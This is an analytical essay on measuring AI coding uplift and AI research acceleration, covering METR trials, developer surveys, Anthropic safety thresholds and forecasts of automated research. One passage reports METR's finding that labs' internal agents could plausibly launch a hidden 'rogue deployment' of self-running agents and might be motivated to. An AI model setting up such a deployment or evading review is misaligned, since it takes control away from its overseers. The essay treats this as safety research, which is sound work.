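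METR checked the model's estimates of time without AI against 34 human estimates. Four people estimated the time for 26 of their own sessions, and one estimated eight more from the resulting pull requests and issues. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and the correlation between them was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. This result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's check on software tasks, in which the correlation with recorded working times was about 0.46 for Claude's estimates and 0.67 for developers' own. Anthropic gave Claude only the title and description of each task, while METR's model had access to the finished work and its estimates were compared with people's guesses. METR's high correlation therefore shows that the model's estimates tend to agree with the staff's, though both could be wrong.

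METR calls the factor a "soft upper bound" on a person's true uplift, for several reasons. The model's estimates were mostly longer than the human estimates. It estimated each session separately, so it could count work that a later session undid. It also tended to count the agent's work as successful if the person left without complaining. Of the eight pull requests that one person assessed, 3.5 were work they would not have done without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated hours. When METR asked several of the staff how much faster Claude Code had made them that day, every answer was below the model's estimate for that person.

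The bound is not strict because the factor covers only Claude Code use. The overall uplift of someone who gained even more from AI on other work could exceed the bound, though METR thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

More often, work done without AI lowers the overall uplift. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with Claude Code, with a fourfold saving, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the coding would take 16 hours and the meetings four, so the uplift on this new mix of tasks is 20/8, or 2.5. If she also divided her day evenly before she had AI, and AI speeds up all of her old coding fourfold, her old day's work would now take one hour of coding and four of meetings. The uplift on her old tasks is then 8/5, or 1.6. A reported "fourfold saving" can therefore be accurate for the coding sessions even though her whole day's work has sped up by much less.

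### Hours of work in a day of merged code

Epoch AI applied the method to the public repository for OpenAI's Codex, where outsiders can see the merged code but not the sessions that produced it. It used three models to estimate how long one experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce each merged pull request from 41 core contributors. Epoch took the middle estimate and divided the hours evenly among the days on which the contributor had made commits for that pull request. It then added up each contributor's hours for each day to estimate how much unassisted work that day's output represented.

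| Quarter | Days with contributions | At least 12 hours' work | At least 24 hours' work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The 24-hour threshold is a clever choice because nobody can do more than 24 hours of unassisted work in a day. Epoch highlights the rise from 2% to 8%, but the 2% represents only two days. The rise from the second half of 2025 to the spring of 2026 is larger and based on more data.

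The level is less certain than the trend. The three models ranked pull requests by size in much the same order, but for a typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If all the estimates were double the true figures, the 8% would be days with at least 12 hours of work, which a determined engineer can manage without AI. Commit dates are also a rough guide to when people worked. A contributor who spent a week on a change and committed it all on Friday would appear to have done a week's work in a day.

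An error of constant size couldn't produce the trend, but the models' estimates would also rise if agents had started writing longer code for the same features, or if contributors had started committing their work in larger pieces. Epoch treats the hours as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The data don't include time spent with AI, so they can't be used to calculate a time savings factor like METR's.

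Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the value of code from its amount. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If they used to spend half their time coding, and if code and other work combine to produce value the way documents and pull requests do in METR's example, then value has risen by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa found that this figure hardly changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other research work.

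The estimate changes more if the extra lines are worth less. For ten developers in METR's first trial, pull requests had perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when AI was allowed (interval 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code has become longer by the same factor, the eightfold rise is about 4.4-fold after adjusting for length. With that smaller rise, a version of Kwa's model in which AI speeds up unimportant code the most gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

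Kwa's best guess is an uplift of about 2.5, counting only the effect of coding agents. Nate Rush, a colleague, thought the real increase in useful code might be closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold, which would mean an uplift of about 1.6 by the square-root formula. They disagree mainly about how much of the new code is padding or was hardly worth writing, which someone with access to the code could check.

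### What developers say they gain

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and asked separately about speed and value. For speed, respondents estimated how much longer their tasks would take without AI. For value, they answered three differently worded questions about how much less their work would be worth without AI. In one, they estimated how long it would have taken them to deliver equally valuable work without AI. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, all without AI, an employer would need to replace them.

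The median answer for speed was 3 times, while the medians for the three value questions were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed would be expected to be higher if people answer that question by thinking of their new tasks. METR, which had expected a wider gap, gives the example of an academic who spends 10% of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI doesn't help with the rest of the week's work, the speed gain is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 times, even if the website has little value.

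Respondents also answered one of the value questions for two other dates. The median retrospective estimate for March 2025 was 1.3 times, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. The 2025 estimate is close to what developers in METR's first trial believed at the time, but their measured result was a slowdown. Agreement between surveys is therefore weak evidence that the answers are right.

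METR recruited a non-random sample through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. People with strong views about AI may have been more likely to finish a long survey. Two of the questions about value should have produced nearly the same answer but didn't, which suggests that people found them hard.

METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. If people's pay matched the value of their work, accepting 71% of their salary would imply that they produce about 1.4 times (1/0.71) as much value with AI as without it. This is at the low end of the survey's other answers.

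METR considers the salary figure weak evidence, with good reason. Most of the extra value employees produce with AI usually goes to their employers, so an engineer could double her output and still be unwilling to pay for the tool herself. She might also pay for it just because it makes the work more pleasant. A large pay cut hurts more per dollar than a small one, so the amount people will give up can't be converted directly into a productivity gain.

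The data also have problems. METR didn't know what people earned, so Claude Opus 4.6 estimated their salaries from their employers and locations. The answers varied enormously, and some people offered more than their whole estimated salary. Nobody had to pay what they offered, whereas the developers who refused to join METR's second trial gave up real pay. METR suggests that a future survey could take away some people's AI tools for a month and ask employers what the tools are worth to them.

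METR checked whether the most extreme claims were plausible by examining the seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It found public results for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions did not match what it knew of agents' abilities. A fifth person seemed to have agents doing a lot of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as greater speed or quantity than as a tenfold gain in value. METR had too little information to judge the other two.

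METR did not clearly confirm any of the seven claims. This doesn't show that the median is equally inflated, because the largest errors in any survey are likely to be among the largest answers. METR thinks averages as high as those it found are plausible, but that people might give lower answers if they thought about the questions longer. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also criticized the company's use of a staff survey, partly because of the survey's small sample and framing.

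### The tasks people bring to agents

The main weakness of session records is that people usually bring an agent tasks they expect it to do well, which can make the agent look more capable than it does on a fixed set of tasks. On METR's fixed set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 2 hours. Anthropic reports that in records of real use from November 2025, the same model succeeded half the time on tasks of about 3.5 hours through the API and about 19 hours in the chatbot.

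Selection is only part of the explanation. Chatbot users can break a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way, while the model works alone in METR's tests. Anthropic also had Claude judge success from the conversations, without the strict tests of a benchmark. Still, 19 hours is a badly misleading measure of what Claude could do with an arbitrary task.

Session records tend to overstate the gain from AI because they leave out the tasks on which it helps least. METR's second trial probably understated the gain, since developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The two methods could give upper and lower limits on the gain if they covered the same people, but so far they haven't.

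Selection can also hide improvement. Suppose half of a developer's tasks are easy for an agent, which succeeds on 90% of them, and half are hard, with 30% success. She gives it only the easy ones, so its recorded success rate is 90%. A new model then raises the rate on hard tasks to 60%, and she starts handing those over as well. The recorded rate falls to 75%, even though the rate the agent would achieve on all her tasks has risen from 60% to 75%.

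Success in a session is also difficult to judge. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had chosen to publish their logs with their code. A language model rated each session from 0 to 100, and 87.5% scored at least 50. Yet developers committed only 59% of the code that agents wrote, and in Claude Code sessions, users interrupted or objected to the agent's work on half of all turns. A session can evidently end well even when the developer has had to spend time on many corrections.

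The average rating was 73. Baumann and colleagues note that this average covers only the sessions they captured, and that it would fall to 59 if another 20% of all sessions had been abandoned and were rated zero.

Some of the apparent successes may also contain faults that nobody noticed. When the agent wrote almost all the code, developers kept 65% of what it produced, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. That could mean the agent's work was better or that developers checked it less. An automatic security scanner found about three times as many new vulnerabilities per line in commits written almost entirely by agents, so it is plausible that developers checked less. METR's transcript study would count faulty work as successful if the user moved on to something else.

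Despite these problems, session records cover work that benchmarks leave out. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the most common specific request, at 18% of prompts, was for help understanding existing code. In a quarter of the sessions, people wrote all the committed code themselves and used the agent for other things, such as finding bugs. A benchmark that grades only patches can't measure how useful this help is.

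Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. It found that people usually decide what to do and Claude decides how to do it, and that Claude does more work per instruction for people who know more about the subject. A successful session therefore partly reflects the user's skill, so the same agent could look better when experts use it.

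Selection matters less when the question is whether an agent can do a particular piece of work at all. If an agent has finished a difficult piece of real work with little help, and someone has checked the result, then it can do at least that work, however carefully the user chose it. METR similarly regards impressive one-off sessions as genuine evidence of capability. A benchmark might have no task like the work done in such a session. But to find out how often the agent would succeed at similar work, researchers would also need the tasks that the user decided not to give it.

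## Using evidence from use in safety forecasts

Much of the planning in AI safety depends on when AI will greatly speed up AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that, according to some economic models, automating this research could compress many years of progress into months. Companies and governments would have far less time to find and fix problems in each new generation of models. Since much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments, forecasters pay close attention to coding agents. They relied mainly on one benchmark measure at the start of 2026, but by the end of the year they were also using staff surveys, revenue and data from inside a lab. The weaknesses of evidence from use therefore now affect the forecasts.

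### The time horizon and its ceiling

The benchmark measure is the time horizon, which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Agents attempt more than a hundred software tasks, six times each. Paid experts do most of the same tasks, so that METR knows how long each one takes a person. METR then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

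where *p* is the agent's predicted chance of completing a task that takes an expert *t* hours, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter. If *b* were 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and agents usually finish them several times faster than people do. The 50% chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, and an agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

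METR's experts averaged about five years' experience but were new to the tasks, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. A developer who knows the code works faster, as the one who wrote `kernS` did, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to less than two hours of her work. The tasks are also self-contained and mostly about software, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones.

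METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. As of August, Mythos Preview was the newest model on the list. METR had already noted in January that even its enlarged task set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

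The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had built its model around the time horizon measure. The model predicted when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for its arrival moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. But nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether the trend in time horizons will steepen. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called these unknowns "huge weaknesses" and added two measures based on use: coding uplift and revenue.

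They extrapolate uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1 means no help at all. If uplift is 1.5 and the excess over 1 doubles every six months, uplift will be 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after 18 months. If developers exaggerate and the true figure today is 1.25, every later milestone comes one doubling, or six months, later. A constant exaggeration therefore causes a limited error in this kind of forecast. An exaggeration that grows over time causes a larger error because it distorts the doubling time.

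METR's survey of technical workers shows how much the forecast depends on the assumed trend. The median answers to one question about the value of their work were 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, so the excess over 1 more than tripled in a year. If that excess grew at the same rate for another year, the median would be about 4.3 times by March 2027, but the respondents expected 2.5 times.

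Revenue has the advantage of measuring what customers actually pay. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Todd points out that Anthropic had been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold, and that Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. Such a shift can raise the combined growth rate even if neither company speeds up. For example, if two companies start with equal revenue and one grows 3.5-fold a year and the other 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 6.75-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second.

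### Safety thresholds and staff surveys

AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which commit them to stronger precautions when a model reaches a stated level of ability. Benchmarks are useful here mainly for ruling out an ability. If a model fails easy research tasks, it presumably can't automate research. If it passes nearly all of them, the results give little evidence about whether it can. When its models reached that point, Anthropic began asking its own staff whether the models could automate research.

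The first samples were very small. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.5, the document that reports its safety tests, Anthropic surveyed 18 people, mostly heavy users of Claude Code within the company's top ranks of usage. According to a forum post by wunan, the median response was that productivity had doubled, and the mean was that it had more than tripled. One reader replied that a true gain of more than 50% would surprise them, because developers had badly misjudged their speed in METR's first trial.

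For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 people and reported that none thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. If 17% of such staff had thought so, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about 5% of the time. METR found that Anthropic's risk report had counted one missing answer as a "no", and METR wanted finer-grained answer options. Its more basic objection was that AI could accelerate research substantially, and so create much of the same danger, well before it replaced anybody, and a question about replacement can't detect that acceleration.

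In March 2026, the median answer in an Anthropic survey was a fourfold increase in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers one reading of such an answer, called "serial labor acceleration". In this sense, a fourfold gain means that the AI is as valuable to the company as having every employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking as well as coding, for each hour that passes, with no AI and no burnout. Redwood's analyst thought a gain that large very unlikely. A reader commenting on the Redwood blog suggested that outsiders draft the survey they would like labs to run. The reader also argued that asking how much AI speeds up current work is fairly useless because AI changes which work a company does.

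### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Anthropic's framework has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets it if its models are improving twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the reason. Whether Anthropic has met it is in dispute. In a public report in August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and described a true figure above 2 as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

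In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 judged the risk from automated research to be low, with acceleration in line with current trends. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, likewise objects to Anthropic's decision that the next model did not cross it.

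The fullest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the method. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, with staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores on one scale. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

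Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Overall, METR estimates a doubling, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

A faster rise in scores doesn't show that AI caused it. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders can therefore check the figure for the rise in scores much better than the share that METR attributes to AI.

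### From one lab's speedup to a forecast

Five days after METR published its estimate, the AI Futures Project used it to revise its forecast dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the estimate to imply that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, simple arithmetic gives about the same result (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). In even the group's most aggressive August forecast, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

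They then used several methods to predict when AI would reach the level of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

| Method | Date |
| --- | --- |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
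| Trend in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in staff's own reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They call METR's estimate the biggest influence on their views.

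The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Several start from the same year of unusually fast progress at one company, and two depend on what its staff report. If the figure that includes all developers is right, the same arithmetic gives an AI speedup of about 1.3 instead of 1.7. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, their model gave later dates, because it then implied slower growth. So the February date is sensitive to a number for which METR gives a wide range.

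Comparing the estimate with staff surveys requires a further step, since researchers also need computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research is proportional to

(labor)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45.

With compute held fixed, doubling the pace of progress takes a labor uplift of 3.5. Cotra estimates about 10. In her analysis, progress comes from algorithms and training compute, and AI improves only the algorithms, so they must improve two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally, the labor needed grows with the square of that speedup, to 4 to 9 times as much. She then raises the estimate because new ideas get harder to find when researchers use up the easy ones faster.

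Informal reports from Anthropic staff put their uplift at about 12. This fits a doubling of progress surprisingly well by Cotra's reasoning, but Greenblatt's formula implies that research would be nearly four times as fast, well above METR's estimate. The same survey answer can therefore support METR's estimate or look badly inflated, depending on the model used to convert it into research speed, and nobody has tested such a model at this scale.

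### What use can add

Evidence from use covers work that the time horizon leaves out, such as repairs in old codebases with unwritten rules. It also exposes faults that graders overlook, like those that led maintainers to reject about half of the passing patches in METR's review. It can also show partial automation, such as when a company finds that agents now write most of its experiments while people still choose them. Forecasters might miss that change if they asked only whether agents had replaced researchers.

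The amount of work people let agents do unchecked also matters directly for safety. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found it plausible that these companies' own agents could set up a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge, and that they might have a motive to do so. Such a group would be easier to miss in a company where nobody checks most of what agents do.

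That kind of trust can grow even if the agents are unreliable. A rising share of unreviewed changes could mean that agents make fewer mistakes, or that reviewers are tired and have too much to read. A company could find out which by having senior engineers inspect a random sample of the unreviewed changes every month. If the share of changes with serious faults stays the same while the number of unreviewed changes triples, three times as many changes with serious faults are getting through.

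### Where evidence from use falls short

Outside developers can only use models that companies have released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump, with no lasting change of pace. The acceleration is visible only in the unreleased internal models. Public data on adoption arrive later still. If a lab uses a model for three months before release, customers take six months to adopt it, and a survey takes three more, the results describe what the lab had a year earlier. If the pace of progress has doubled, the lab has since made as much progress as it used to make in two years.

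Ordinary use also provides little evidence about the most dangerous abilities. Few developers ask an agent to help design a pathogen, and companies block many such requests, so a clean usage record doesn't show that an agent lacks these abilities. Companies have to assign such tasks themselves to test for them. Mowshowitz quotes from Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, in which teams worked on a scenario involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model, though they could only guess at what they would have done alone. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The tests also found problems with the product's tools and frequent lapses of judgment, such as citing literature that was only loosely relevant.

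Adoption depends on more than ability, as the gap between old and new GitHub projects showed. Most of the developers in METR's first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down on average.

### Delegation and non-use as evidence

Bayes' theorem can test the rule that sustained delegation supports the claim that an agent can do a kind of work, while non-use is only weak evidence against it. A forecaster who sees delegation should multiply the odds that the agent can do the work by the probability of delegation if it can, divided by the probability of delegation if it can't. For non-use, the forecaster should use the probabilities of non-use instead. The percentages below are invented.

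| Setting | Chance of delegation if able | Chance if not able | Delegation multiplies the odds by | Non-use multiplies the odds by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious company that checks the work | 10% | 1% | 10 | 0.91 |
| AI lab with free access to the agent | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 0.13 |
| Popular tool whose results nobody checks | 70% | 60% | 1.2 | 0.75 |

The rule works well in the cautious company. Someone who starts with even odds that the agent can do the work would still give it a 48% chance after seeing no delegation. In the lab, the same observation lowers the chance to 11%, because staff have free access to the agent and want to use it, so they would probably have delegated to it if it worked. With the popular tool, delegation is almost no evidence of ability, since people would delegate even if the tool couldn't do the work.

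METR judged the risk from Opus 4.6 to be very low partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key area of research after its release. This inference is reasonable because the model was widely available and people would want to announce such an achievement. It would be weak for an unreleased model, or for a criminal use that people would hide.

Delegation is good evidence that agents can do a task only if somebody checks the results and would stop delegating if they were bad. When people would very likely have used a capable agent, the fact that they don't use one is good evidence that agents can't yet do the task. A forecaster who wants to know what agents can't yet do should therefore ask what AI researchers still insist on doing themselves, and give less weight to what banks or old open-source projects have yet to adopt.

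### Whether slow adoption limits automated research

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by human and organizational change than by gains in capability. They reject the view that superintelligence will remove these bottlenecks, which they call technological determinism, and want much more attention paid to society's resilience. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) had already argued that change would be gradual, comparing AI to electricity and the internet. The adoption data fit this view well. Microsoft engineers could use a command-line agent for free, but whether they tried it still depended heavily on whether their colleagues had.

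The AI Futures forecasters and Cotra expect automated research to advance quickly despite this kind of friction. A lab that automates its own research doesn't have to persuade hospitals or banks to change how they work. Its staff build the agents, have early access to them and want them to succeed. Better agents help build better ones. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within the next year, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

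The two predictions conflict less when stated precisely, because a lab could automate most of its research in 2027 while most companies worked much as they did in 2025. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore weak evidence against the forecasters' prediction about labs, as rapid automation at one lab would be against Kapoor and colleagues' claim about society.

The forecasters disagree with Kapoor and colleagues about whether progress on well-defined tasks carries over to open-ended ones. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between the two. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic wrote in April that AI's effect was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". If people still have to decide which experiments are worth running, faster coding will help less and less. The forecasters expect judgment to improve too, and their straight-line method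 extrapolates that skill.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their AI 2027 scenario predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. METR's estimate then put the speedup from AI five months ahead of the scenario. The forecasters have published their errors, which run in both directions, so their record doesn't settle the matter. On AI research specifically, they have the more relevant evidence, because it comes from inside a lab. But it covers one company and about a year, and it provides little information about research judgment. It would be useful to measure how often researchers let agents choose the next experiment, and how those experiments turn out.

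### Measurements that would help

Logging abandoned and withheld tasks would take little effort and would remove a large selection effect. Suppose a team lists 100 tasks before starting, gives 60 to an agent and accepts 48 of the results. The agent's success rate on all 100 could be anywhere from 48% to 88%, depending on how it would have done on the other 40. If the team then picks 10 of those 40 at random, tries the agent on them and accepts four, the best estimate is 48 + 16, or 64%. This takes ten extra runs, some reviewing time and the work of keeping the list. In METR's trials, developers listed tasks in advance, but in the second trial many left tasks off the list. SWE-chat's published session logs start only once a developer has opened an agent.

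Surveying the same developers repeatedly would supply the missing data on churn and remove the distortion that arises when each survey reaches different people. The main difficulties are paying people to stay in the panel and dealing with dropouts, who may be the ones who gave up on AI. JetBrains' published results don't follow individuals. METR had ten developers return for its second trial, but they chose to come back. METR could also test its respondents' forecast of a 2.5-fold gain in value by asking the same people again in March 2027.

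Managers see what a team delivers and what it leaves undone, so they could give a view of AI's effect that doesn't depend on how pleasant or fast the work felt to the person doing it. But a manager who bought the licenses may want to defend the purchase, and few managers can separate the effect of AI from other reasons a team did well. Their answers would be more useful if they rated finished work without knowing who had used AI. Such a survey would require little beyond the managers' time and the effort of hiding who used AI. METR has suggested asking employers, but its own survey asked respondents, including founders, only about their own work.

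Paying developers to give up AI for a month would address both the refusals that damaged METR's second trial and the unreliability of hypothetical answers. Each developer would state the lowest payment she would accept. The researchers would then draw a price at random and, if it was at least as high as her figure, pay her that price and remove her access. She does best by answering honestly, because her answer affects whether she takes part but not how much she is paid. At METR's median answer of 29% of salary, someone earning $180,000 would need about $4,350 for the month, so paying 100 such people would cost $435,000, excluding their employers' losses. The study would still exaggerate the gain from AI for anyone out of practice at working without it. METR has proposed removing access in a future study. The closest precedent discussed above is the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, who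 paid Google users to use Bing for two weeks.

Random holdouts inside labs would be the most informative evidence for forecasts of automated research. When a new internal model is ready, a lab could give it to a randomly chosen half of its teams at once and to the rest four weeks later. This would remove the difference between eager and reluctant users, and it would test the models that matter most. If 50 people worked at half their potential speed during the delay, the lab would lose about 25 person-months of work, a serious loss in a race with competitors. The measured gain would also be too small, because teams share code and those without the model would still benefit from it. Like METR's pilot with Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, the comparison would not show the total gain from AI.

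Companies can run randomized trials with their own staff, as Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm did with early Copilot. AI labs may already run such comparisons in private. The data Anthropic showed METR included analyses of AI speedup, but outsiders can't judge how strong those analyses are without the redacted evidence. A lab could publish a holdout's design and estimated effect without revealing how it trains its models.
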